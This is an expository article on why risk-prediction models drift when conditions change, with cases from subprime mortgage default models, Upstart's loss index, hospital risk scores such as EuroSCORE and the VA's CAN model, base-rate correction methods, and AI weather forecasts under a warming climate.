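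Nobody outside the lender can observe soft information, so the evidence for this account is indirect. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had come to rely on little else. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores. As a control, Rajan and colleagues fitted models on loans with incomplete documents from the late 1990s and used them to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. The predictions fell below actual defaults by about one percentage point on average, which was not significantly different from zero. The control shows that such a model worked while conditions lasted, but not which change ended them.

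Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relations estimated from past behavior may fail once people's incentives change. The journal version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes the incentive more broadly. Lenders who sell their loans gain from issuing those that look good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported ones imply a worse borrower.

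### Refitting on newer loans

An obvious remedy is to keep refitting the model. When Rajan and colleagues fitted it on all loans from 1997 to 2004, the shortfall for 2005 fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points. With 2005 added to the training data, the shortfall for 2006 fell from 25.5 to 15.1 points. Refitting removed about two fifths of the error in each case. These results overstate what a lender could have gained at the time, because two-year outcomes for loans made in 2005 were not complete until the end of 2007. A lender in 2006 would have had to use older loans or shorter records.

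In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested refitting over a longer period and on a broader range of mortgages. They trained a separate model on the loans made in each year from 2004 to 2016, then used each model to predict how many loans from every other year would default within two years. The default rate on home-purchase loans ranged from 11.8% for those made in 2007 to 1.4% for 2015.

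The model trained on purchase loans from 2015 underestimated 2007 defaults by 84%, and the one trained on 2007 loans overestimated 2015 defaults by 363%. An overestimate that large would lead a lender to reject many borrowers who would have repaid. Even a one-year gap caused large errors. The 2006 model underestimated 2007 defaults by 37%, and the 2007 model overestimated 2006 defaults by 47%.

The model's one-year forecasts of the total number of defaults were less accurate than simply using the previous year's default rate. Applying the 2006 rate of 8.6% to 2007 would have predicted 27% too few defaults, and applying the 2007 rate to 2006 would have predicted 37% too many. The model could still have been useful for telling riskier borrowers from safer ones, which Kiefer and Mayock did not set out to measure.

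Kiefer and Mayock also gave the models information that no lender has in advance: how local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates would change over the two years after each loan. This reduced the 2006 model's error for 2007 purchase loans from 37% to 12%. It helped less over longer gaps. Even with this information, a model trained on 2009 data predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015. Private securitization of mortgages had almost disappeared by then, so they argue that it cannot be the general reason such models fail. That is a fair objection to treating securitization as the only cause, though it may still have been the main one before 2005.

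The estimated effect of each input changed as well. In the 2007 data, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. In the 2016 data, the difference was 0.9 points for purchase loans. The lower base rate explains part of this drop, because the same shift in log-odds moves a small probability by fewer percentage points. That alone would have reduced the effect to about a sixth of its earlier size, but it fell to a twentieth, so the relationship between down payment and default had probably changed too.

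Kiefer and Mayock repeated the exercise with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can represent more complicated relations between inputs than logistic regression can. The forests usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately than logistic regression. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the logistic regressions more stable but had little effect on the forests.

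### Analysts who predicted the losses

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, asked why investors had not seen the losses coming. They split the growth in foreclosures into two factors:

change in foreclosures over time = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices over time

To find out which of the two factors investors had misjudged, Gerardi and colleagues read what analysts at five large banks and the rating agencies wrote from 2004 to 2006.

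In August 2005, one bank's analysts assigned probabilities to five scenarios for house prices. They gave 50% to annual growth slowing to 5%, and 15% each to annual growth of 8%, annual growth of 11%, and three years without growth. They gave the last 5% to a "meltdown" in which prices fell by 5% a year for three years, and calculated that investors would lose 17.1% of the money originally lent if this happened. House prices then did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario, and market prices in 2008 implied losses of 17 to 22% on such loans.

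The analysts were therefore almost exactly right about what a fall in prices would do. But they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%, so it added just 0.05 × 17.1, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the expected loss. Gerardi and colleagues do not name the bank, but it may have been Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in the crisis that the forecast described. *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, a blog post about *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012), attributes to Lehman a table of conditional forecasts from 2005 that may be the same one.

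During a boom, analysts could still learn how falling prices might affect loans, because prices rose much faster in some cities than in others. In April 2006, another bank compared Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the loans were made and 20% of borrowers were behind on payments, with Bakersfield, California, where the figures were 88% and 2%. Gerardi and colleagues extended that bank's estimated relation between price changes and loan performance to a 20% fall in prices. This predicted a delinquency rate of 35% and losses of 4% after two years. The actual figures for a comparable group of loans were 39% and 4.27%.

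The rating agency Standard & Poor's made the other mistake. In September 2005 it projected lifetime losses of only 5.8% in a severe scenario where house prices fell over two years by 30% for half of the loans and 10% for the rest. Analysts at one of the banks objected that their own figure was more than twice as high. The agency's ratings had an excellent record until then, but that record also came mostly from years of rising house prices. Of the 4,826 mortgage securities it rated BBB between 1978 and 2004, it later upgraded 11.1% and downgraded 2.0%.

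The bank that made this objection was still optimistic because it considered a national fall in prices a remote risk. Its analysts pointed out that annual growth in US house prices had not been negative since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank replied that, after adjusting for inflation, prices had fallen many times. The optimists had taken the base rate of their sample, zero national declines, as a guide to the future, which economists would call the peso problem.

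### A wrong relation and a wrong probability

The two mistakes enter a default forecast in different places. With just two possible regimes, one in which house prices fall and one in which they do not, the forecast for a borrower is

P(default) = P(fall) × P(default if prices fall) + P(no fall) × P(default if they do not)

Suppose a type of borrower defaults 6% of the time if house prices hold up and 30% of the time if they fall, and that the probability of a fall is 30%. The correct forecast is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 6% = 13.2%. An analyst who knows both default rates but gives a fall only a 5% probability will forecast 7.2%. So will an analyst who gives a fall the correct 30% probability but thinks only 10% of borrowers would then default. If prices do fall, 30% of the borrowers default and both forecasts are wrong by the same amount. To find out which mistake each analyst made, someone has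 to ask them beforehand what default rate they expect if prices fall.

Before house prices fall, analysts can check whether defaults respond to prices as a model predicts, because they have thousands of loans from places where prices grew at different rates. The probability of a national fall is much harder to check, because a single event affects every loan at once. A million mortgages from one boom provide a lot of evidence about borrowers but only roughly one observation of the housing market. For the same reason, the crisis does not prove that a probability of 5% was too low, since events with that probability happen one time in 20. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether the fall was predictable.

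The remedies differ as well. A lender can reduce errors in the relation by refitting the model or collecting the missing information about borrowers. Neither step supplies the probability of a regime absent from the data, but a bank can still test whether it would survive the bad scenario, however unlikely it seems. For that purpose, the loss estimate of 17.1% was more useful than any average over the five scenarios. The analysts who produced it did not discuss its consequences, although their own tables implied widespread defaults even among highly rated securities.

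### How much each mistake explains

Each study contains evidence for the other's explanation. When Rajan and colleagues added the actual growth in state house prices over the two years after each loan, the refitted model's shortfall fell by two fifths for 2005 loans, from 8.3 to 4.9 points, and by three fifths for 2006 loans, from 15.1 to 6.1. The addition made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

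Gerardi and colleagues tested whether someone in 2004 could have correctly estimated the relation between house prices and defaults. They fitted models on data up to the end of that year, then supplied the actual path of house prices. The model predicted that 9.3% of subprime loans made nationally in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of those made in 2004, but the actual increase was far larger.

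They also had property records from Massachusetts, where prices had fallen by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. The model fitted on 1990 to 2004, which included part of that slump, did worse in the next one than the model fitted on 2000 to 2004. It accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among subprime buyers from 2005, compared with 63% for the other model. But few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, and the longer sample put these buyers' risk of foreclosure at 3.4 times that of other buyers. The shorter sample put it at 5.5 times, and data through 2007 at 7.3 times.

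The shorter sample had almost no homeowners who owed more than their house was worth. The model fitted to it succeeded because its mathematical form happened to extend to that situation in about the right way, which an analyst in 2004 could not have been sure of. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that results varied with the specification, so anyone who wanted to remain optimistic could have picked the one that predicted the fewest defaults.

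The changed relation therefore better explains the steady shortfall of 4 to 8 points on loans made up to 2004, and the fall in prices better explains much of the jump afterwards. A study of two housing cycles in Massachusetts by Gerardi, Shapiro and Willen supports giving prices the larger role in the crisis as a whole. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Did Weak Lending Standards Really Drive the Crisis?*, they conclude that there would have been no major foreclosure crisis without the fall in prices, whatever lenders had done to their standards. They add that, given the fall, foreclosures would have risen substantially even under the standards of 2002, though the rise would have been much smaller without subprime lending.

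Some error remains even when a model is given the path of house prices, and its cause is harder to identify. Borrowers may have been worse in ways the data didn't record, as Rajan and colleagues argue, or the model may underestimate how sharply defaults rise when owners have no equity left. Gerardi and colleagues wrote that no research had separated the two explanations.

Rising house prices had also hidden both problems. A borrower who could not keep up with payments could sell the house at a profit or refinance, and the old loan went into the data as a success. As long as prices kept rising, careless lending had little effect on the default rate.

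### Upstart and its macro index

The American company Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans, most of them unsecured. In 2020 and 2021, government payments and pauses on other debts helped many Americans keep up with their loans. A model trained on the outcomes of those years would have learned an unusually low default rate. The support then ended, and inflation and defaults rose. Lenders and investors who bought the loans needed to know whether Upstart's model had stopped working or whether economic conditions had worsened for all borrowers.

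Upstart's answer is the Upstart Macro Index, which it calculates from losses on personal loans made through its platform. A value of 1.0 stands for the losses it would expect in a normal economy, so a value of 1.5 means that losses are 50% higher than that. In effect, the index splits losses into two factors:

losses = losses expected from these borrowers in a normal economy × index

The first factor depends on Upstart's assessment of individual borrowers, and the second is meant to reflect the state of the economy. If lenders would normally lose 4% of the money they lend to one group of borrowers and 8% of what they lend to another, an index of 1.5 raises those losses to 6% and 12%. The second group is still twice as risky as the first, but a lender who set interest rates based on the normal losses would lose more than planned on both.

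The index has been above 1.0 since early 2022, according to Upstart (2026), and peaked at 1.68 in 2024. At that level, forecasts based on a normal economy would have been 40% below actual losses. The index had fallen to 1.35 by February 2026 but rose to 1.49 in May. The latest value, published on November 3, 2026, is 1.53, up from 1.49 in early October.

Recent UMI values are provisional. BriefGlance's *Upstart's UMI Holds Steady in April 2026 Amid Consumer Spending Pressures*, a summary on a business news site, gives April's first published value as 1.46, within the range seen since May 2025. The same update lowered the value for March from 1.42 to 1.37. Upstart (2026) then revised April to 1.43 when it published the figure for May. These revisions are as large as many of the monthly changes.

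Upstart has a stake in the index, because its model looks better when the economy accounts for more of its losses. The index also depends on Upstart's own estimate of what loan losses would be in normal times. If applicants become riskier in ways the model doesn't record, losses exceed that estimate and the index can rise even if the economy has not changed. Rajan and colleagues found this problem in mortgages, and a ratio of actual to expected losses cannot distinguish it from a recession.

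How to read the index also depends on what counts as "normal". By November 2026, it had been above 1.0 for more than four and a half years, including months with low unemployment (4.3% in April 2026, according to BriefGlance). Either households with personal loans have been under unusual strain throughout, as high prices and low savings might suggest, or the baseline comes from unusually good conditions. If 1.5 were the new normal, today's economy would be close to average and the model's original loss estimates would have been too low.

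Outsiders could check some of this by comparing the index with losses at other lenders that serve similar borrowers. To check the ranking, they would need default rates for each of Upstart's risk groups over time. A model can still rank people accurately after its probabilities have become wrong, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened from one index for the whole portfolio.

Upstart states that the index is not designed to predict future economic conditions or the future performance of its loans. It describes losses already occurring, whereas a personal loan typically runs for several years. If a lender had used the February 2026 value of 1.35 to price new loans, losses would have been running 13% above that assumption by November. A lender who corrects a model for current conditions must still judge how likely those conditions are to change, as mortgage analysts had to in 2005.

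## Hospital risk models when event rates change

Hospitals use risk models to decide which patients to watch closely, treat early or call in for a checkup. Hospitals usually learn the outcomes within days or months, so researchers can leave a model unchanged and track its forecasts for a decade. Typically, the model still ranks patients about as well as it did at first, but its probabilities match actual event rates less and less closely, which researchers call calibration drift.

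### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops during a hospital stay. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict it, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals nationwide in 2003. Some were regressions and others were machine learning models, including a random forest and a neural network. They then tested each model, unchanged, on the next nine years of admissions.

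*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models that forecast patients' risk of kidney injury. Over the study period, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The models' c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75. The c-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher forecast than one who did not, and for yes-or-no outcomes it equals the area under the ROC curve. But all seven models came to overestimate the risk. If a model's average forecast had stayed at 7.7%, it would have been about 24% too high by the end.

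The overestimate grew over the years in the regressions but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the overall rise to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between models to changes in how strongly the inputs predicted it. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same subject, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission. For those deaths, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so this stability may not be specific to machine learning. Random forests may also lack this advantage outside hospitals, since they usually did worse than logistic regression on the mortgages Kiefer and Mayock studied.

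The gap was much larger in heart surgery. The EuroSCORE model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, its average forecast was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. At the end, its average forecast was 7.6%, while only 2.8% died, so it overestimated deaths by a factor of 2.7. Its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. The scores did not reflect improvements in anesthesia, surgery and aftercare. Those improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients.

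*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. A hospital can correct level drift by re-estimating the baseline risk, but structural drift changes the weights of the inputs and requires refitting the model. Of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death, 15 differed significantly between eras, which suggests structural drift. Yet when the researchers tested a model on later patients, it still distinguished those who died from those who survived as well as before but predicted too many deaths overall, because the changes in individual associations partly canceled out.

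Discrimination can also come from recognizing groups with high base rates, as on Hamill and Juras's two islands. Van Calster and colleagues cite a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls. When they also matched patients on hospital variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Such a model could lose its discrimination if the hospital replaced its scanners.

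### A deployed model for five million veterans

The VA uses a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate the probability that a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Staff use the scores to plan care for more than five million veterans. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5, which the VA trained on 2016 records and deployed in January 2019. They calculated its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with deaths and hospital admissions over the next 90 days.

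The average forecast risk of death or hospital admission was 3.7% in both the first and the last year. The actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the average forecast went from nearly correct to about a quarter too high. The area under the ROC curve stayed stable. The calibration errors appeared among the patients with the highest predicted risk, for whom the forecasts matter most.

To plan care, the VA converts the forecasts to percentile ranks, and several of its offices treat the top 10% as high risk. The share of this group who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, and nearly all of the drop follows from the lower base rate. In each year, the group contained 48% of all patients who had an event. Because there were fewer events and the group was the same size, a smaller share of its members had one. If the group had contained exactly the same share of these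 patients in both years, the figure would still have fallen to 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues count the drop as worse performance and estimate that it produced 18,288 additional false positives. Correcting the probabilities would not change who is in the group, because the ranking would stay the same.

The change still matters to anyone who treats the high-risk group as a list of patients in danger. One VA quality measure tracks how many high-risk patients see a palliative care team. Among the patients who saw one, the share who neither died nor were hospitalized within 90 days rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

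Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. The event rate fell from 3.9% among patients scored in December 2018 to 3.1% among those scored in December 2019. The later group's 90-day window ended in March 2020, when the first wave had only just reached the United States. Other causes they mention, such as changes in diagnostic criteria or data quality, probably explain some of the drop. The model drifted just as much when they retrained it without the inputs that had changed most or mattered most, as one would expect if the base rate was the main cause.

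### Sepsis alerts in 2020

The pandemic affected alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more quickly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used model made by Epic, a medical records company. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many.

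Two changes contributed to the higher percentage. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals canceled elective surgery, and the number of alerts per day rose from 953 to 1,363. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the percentage from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were correct. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so more alerts may have been appropriate. Even a correct alert can be a problem when staff are short of time, or when it triggers a response designed for bacterial sepsis and the patient has COVID-19.

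### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a hospital that knows the new rate can correct its forecasts without refitting the model. Saerens and colleagues give the formula, in which r is the model's forecast:

corrected risk = r × (new rate / old rate) ÷ [ r × (new rate / old rate) + (1 − r) × (1 − new rate) / (1 − old rate) ]

Suppose a model trained at a base rate of 10% gives a patient a 20% risk, and the rate is now 5%. The correction multiplies the probability of each outcome by the ratio of its new rate to its old rate, which gives 0.20 × 0.05/0.10 = 0.10 for the event and 0.80 × 0.95/0.90 = 0.844 for no event. The corrected risk is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.844), or about 10.6%. A hospital that treats patients whose risk exceeds 15% would treat this patient based on the original estimate but not the corrected one.

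The correction adds the same constant, here −0.75, to every patient's log-odds. Although the base rate has halved, high risks fall by less than half. An 80% risk falls only to 65%, because strong evidence still matters a lot when the event is rarer.

A hospital that has outcomes from the new period or place can estimate the constant directly from them. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, did this because complications occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. The VA recalibrates its model of hospital deaths every year, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*.

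With enough recent outcomes, a hospital can retrain the whole model. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated this for a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. The Brier score differed by only 0.01, at 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. But without retraining, the model's calibration intercept was 0.32 (the ideal is 0), which corresponds to an error of about 38% in the odds of admission.

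None of these base-rate corrections can help with an event that never occurred in the training data. The old rate is zero, so the model gives every case a probability of zero, and adding any constant to the log-odds leaves that probability at zero. A trading strategy backtested on years without a crash has the same problem.

### Estimating the new rate without outcomes

A hospital may need to correct its forecasts before it knows the outcomes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but one January the model classifies 5% of patients as having it. The true rate may be even higher, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify doubtful cases as negative.

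Their method uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true outcome. With two outcomes, the matrix comes down to two numbers: the share of ill patients that the model flags, called its sensitivity, and the share of healthy patients that it flags, called its false positive rate. The share of all patients that it flags depends on these two numbers and on how many patients are ill. Solving for the base rate gives

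new rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the invented clinic from the first section, the warning sign appears in 40% of ill patients and 6.7% of the others. If the sign now appears in 16.7% of all patients, the clinic can estimate the rate of illness without diagnosing anyone. The estimate is (16.7 − 6.7)/(40 − 6.7), or 30%, which is the correct rate.

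A hospital can estimate the rate of illness even with a biased or badly calibrated model, as long as the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates and the hospital has measured both rates on earlier cases. The smaller the difference between the two rates, the less precise the estimate. In the clinic the difference is 33 percentage points, so an error of one point in the share of patients with the sign becomes an error of three points in the estimated rate of illness. Epidemiologists used such an estimator in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Their contribution includes bounds on the estimator's error and tests on high-dimensional data such as images.

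Saerens and colleagues proposed an iterative method that uses the forecast probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the base rate of the training data.
2. Correct every new patient's forecast to the current estimate of the base rate, using the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected forecasts as the next estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

In the clinic, the original forecasts are 40% with the sign and 6.7% without it. Now that 16.7% of patients have the sign, the average forecast is 12.2%. Correcting the forecasts to that rate raises their average to 14.4%, and repeating the correction moves the estimate towards 30%. It takes 18 rounds to reach 29%, because a single weak sign provides little information. With a more informative model, Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds.

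The researchers compared the two methods on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then applied it to data in which one class made up anywhere from 10% to 90% of the cases. When that class's true share was 10%, the iterative method estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the network's output with the iterative method still raised its accuracy on these cases from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when the researchers supplied the true rate. However, the iterative method needs the original probabilities to be reasonably accurate for the training period.

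### When cases no longer look the same

Both methods assume a pure prior shift, in which the share of patients who are ill may change but ill and healthy patients each still look as they did before. Any change in the forecasts must then come from a change in that share. A hospital cannot fully check this assumption without outcome data.

Suppose instead that only the inputs change, and 20% of the clinic's patients now have the warning sign. The original forecasts are still right, and 13.3% of patients are ill. The confusion-matrix and iterative methods would both estimate that 40% are ill. Adjusting the model to that rate would change its forecasts to 80% and 30% and worsen its Brier score from 0.098 to 0.173.

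The opposite error is just as easy to make. If illness spreads from 10% to 30% of patients while the sign stops predicting illness, and 10% of patients still have the sign, both methods will estimate that 10% are ill. The clinic will then see no reason to correct anything.

The heart surgery data show how this could happen. EuroSCORE's average forecast rose over the decade. Because the model gives higher forecasts to patients who die than to those who survive, either method would have estimated from this rise that mortality had increased, when it had fallen by about a third. The correction would then have raised forecasts that were already too high. Kidney injury may have posed a similar problem, because the veterans became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes while the rate of injury fell.

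A new disease can also change what an outcome means. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. The death rate for patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis was stable at 14.5%. An estimate based on sepsis patients from 2019 would have treated both kinds as the same condition, even when their death rates differed most.

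### Drift detectors

A drift detector monitors a deployed model and raises an alarm when its errors, forecasts or inputs no longer match those of a reference period. It needs data from after the change, so it cannot warn beforehand. How quickly it detects the change depends on which of these it monitors.

Monitoring errors is the most direct approach, but it requires outcomes. CAN's forecasts each take 90 days to resolve, and those of the mortgage models in the previous section took two years. The detector also needs enough cases to distinguish a change from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the event rate from 7.7% to 6.2%, as in the kidney injury study, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 2,300 admissions. A hospital with 500 such admissions a month would need nearly five months of data, plus the time for the last outcomes to arrive. The VA as a whole would collect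 the data far sooner.

Detectors that monitor forecasts or inputs can react within days. Lipton and colleagues test whether the distribution of a model's outputs has changed, which under their assumption happens only if the base rate has changed. Saerens and colleagues test whether a new base rate explains the recent data significantly better than the old one. On their artificial data, the test raised an alarm in all ten runs at every changed rate and in no run where the rate stayed the same. At the hospitals with sepsis alerts, the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 cases.

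The faster alarms are less informative because a change in inputs may do no harm, as when the clinic receives more patients with the sign, and a model can fail without any change in its inputs, as when lenders stopped interviewing applicants. Some changes come from the hospital's own records, so *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical models, also tracks missing inputs and delays in the data, which can reveal changes in how staff work. Regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but do not specify how to detect drift, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to do it routinely.

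### Predictions that change the outcome

A risk model can make its own forecasts wrong by helping doctors prevent the events it predicts. The records then contain patients with a high forecast risk and no event. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened to these patients without the intervention.

Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk without treatment. The hospital treats everyone whose forecast exceeds 15%, and treatment halves the risk, so about 100 patients have the event instead of 200. In a calibration check, the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although its forecast was right for untreated patients. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without including treatment, the new forecast is 10%, so the hospital stops treating such patients and about 200 of the next 1,000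 have the event. Retraining on those records brings the forecast back to 20%, so the hospital resumes treatment and the cycle repeats.

A base-rate correction would cause the same harm, because it would also lower the forecasts when the event rate fell. A drift detector would raise an alarm, but it could not distinguish successful treatment from a healthier population. The event rate among the VA's patients fell by a fifth in the first year after the VA deployed version 2.5 of CAN, and the score may have contributed by helping staff reach patients in time. The drop seems too large, among more than five million people, for that to be the main explanation, but the forecasts and outcomes alone cannot rule it out.

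To separate the two, a hospital has to record who received treatment because of a forecast and estimate what would have happened to them without it. The most reliable way is to withhold forecasts for a random group of patients, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe that acting on the forecasts saves lives. Comparing treated and untreated patients with similar forecasts avoids this problem, but doctors may have chosen whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the records.

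## AI weather models in colder and warmer climates

As the climate warms, AI weather models have to forecast conditions that were rare or absent in their training data. Researchers can test the models on some of these conditions in advance, because physics-based climate models can simulate the weather of a warmer world.

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later, usually six. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. ECMWF trained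 the first operational version of its own AI model, AIFS, on data up to 2022, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). The outcome here is the next state of the weather, and the usual temperature for a place and season corresponds to the base rate.

### Forecasts for 1955, 2023 and 2049

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) reports ten-day forecasts that AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather made from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The weather for 1955 was reconstructed from observations, and that year was about 1.4°C colder than 2023. The weather for 2049 came from a physics-based climate simulation, in which that year was about 1.5°C warmer than 2023. Each forecast started from the real or simulated weather of that day, and the researchers compared it with the weather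 that followed.

The typical temperature error was about as large in 2049 as in 2023. It was larger in 1955, but the forecasts still had skill. The average forecast temperature often drifted towards the training climate. In 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed the globe by 0.3°C over ten days. In 2049, AIFS cooled it by 0.04°C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07°C a day. GraphCast's global average barely moved in 2049 because its warming of the tropical oceans offset its cooling of the land.

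Pangu-Weather also cooled by 0.03°C a day in both 1955 and 2023, so part of its cooling in 2049 is unrelated to the warmer climate. Subtracting that part leaves 0.04°C a day, the same as for AIFS. Over ten days this adds up to 0.4°C, or about a quarter of the warming between 2023 and 2049.

A drift of this size barely affects the usual score, the root mean square error. If a forecast's typical error is 2°C, an additional bias of 0.4°C raises it only to √(2² + 0.4²), or 2.04°C. The drift is also gradual because each forecast starts from the new climate's weather, so the model doesn't have to infer the world's temperature from past averages.

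Over land, the drift was generally strongest where temperatures in 2049 differed most from those in 2023. All three models also cooled the air strongly over the Weddell Sea, near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its sea ice. Sea ice isn't among the models' inputs, so they drifted towards the temperatures that went with the old ice cover. The mortgage models had a similar problem when lenders stopped collecting soft information.

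The 2049 test depends on how accurate the simulation is, and the simulation came from a version of ECMWF's own physics-based model. AIFS and GraphCast were trained partly on data from that model family, and Rackow and colleagues suspect that this helped AIFS in the first two days of its 2049 forecasts. The 1955 test avoids this problem because it uses real weather, although that weather was reconstructed from fewer observations.

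### Winters from 15 to 20 years earlier

The same kind of bias already appears in forecasts of recent weather. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) compared FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecasts with actual land temperatures in the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. The average year in the two models' training data was 1997 or 1998.

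| Average error (°C) | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days ahead | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| 9 days ahead | −0.45 | −0.07 |
| 9 days ahead, hottest 10% | −0.91 | −0.34 |
| 9 days ahead, coldest 10% | about 0 | +0.12 |

Landsberg and Barnes also found that the forecasts' temperatures most closely matched those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Repeating the weather from nine days before gave almost exactly the right average temperature, though it would be a poor guide to any particular day. The forecasts' bias was largest on the hottest days, for which the training data had fewer examples. Days as cold as the coldest tenth of recent winter days were two to three times as common in the training data as days as hot as the hottest tenth.

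The errors in degrees are stronger evidence than the number of years. No period after 2025 was available for matching, so local errors in either direction could only make a forecast look older. That may be why Pangu-Weather's nine-day forecasts seem so dated even though their average error was just 0.07°C. This error was also smaller at nine days than at two, which a steady drift towards the training climate would not produce.

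The third model in the study, ACE2, simulates the climate over decades and takes the concentration of carbon dioxide as an input. Its developers trained it on most years from 1940 to 2022 but left out 1996 to 2010, which Landsberg and Barnes used as the test. The winters ACE2 simulated for that period were 0.35°C too cold on average and again resembled winters 15 to 20 years earlier. The training data included the warmer 2010s, so the model did not need to extrapolate to higher temperatures. The bias seems to come from the bulk of the training data, whose average year was about 1975. It was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most.

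Adding carbon dioxide as an input can also cause a problem. Its concentration rises steadily, so a model can use it as a clock and learn when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) excluded it for this reason when comparing eight AI climate models trained on 1979 to 2014. Given the actual sea temperatures up to 2024, the models simulated the climate about as well as a conventional model, but some underestimated the warming trend. When given sea temperatures 2°C and 4°C higher, the models diverged in their responses. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics-based models give a plausible range for comparison.

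Physics-based models have biases too. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) found that ACE2 was better than the physics-based models at reproducing how warming outside the tropics varies with altitude. Neither kind of model captured the trend in extreme heat over the southwestern United States.

### Hurricanes removed from the training data

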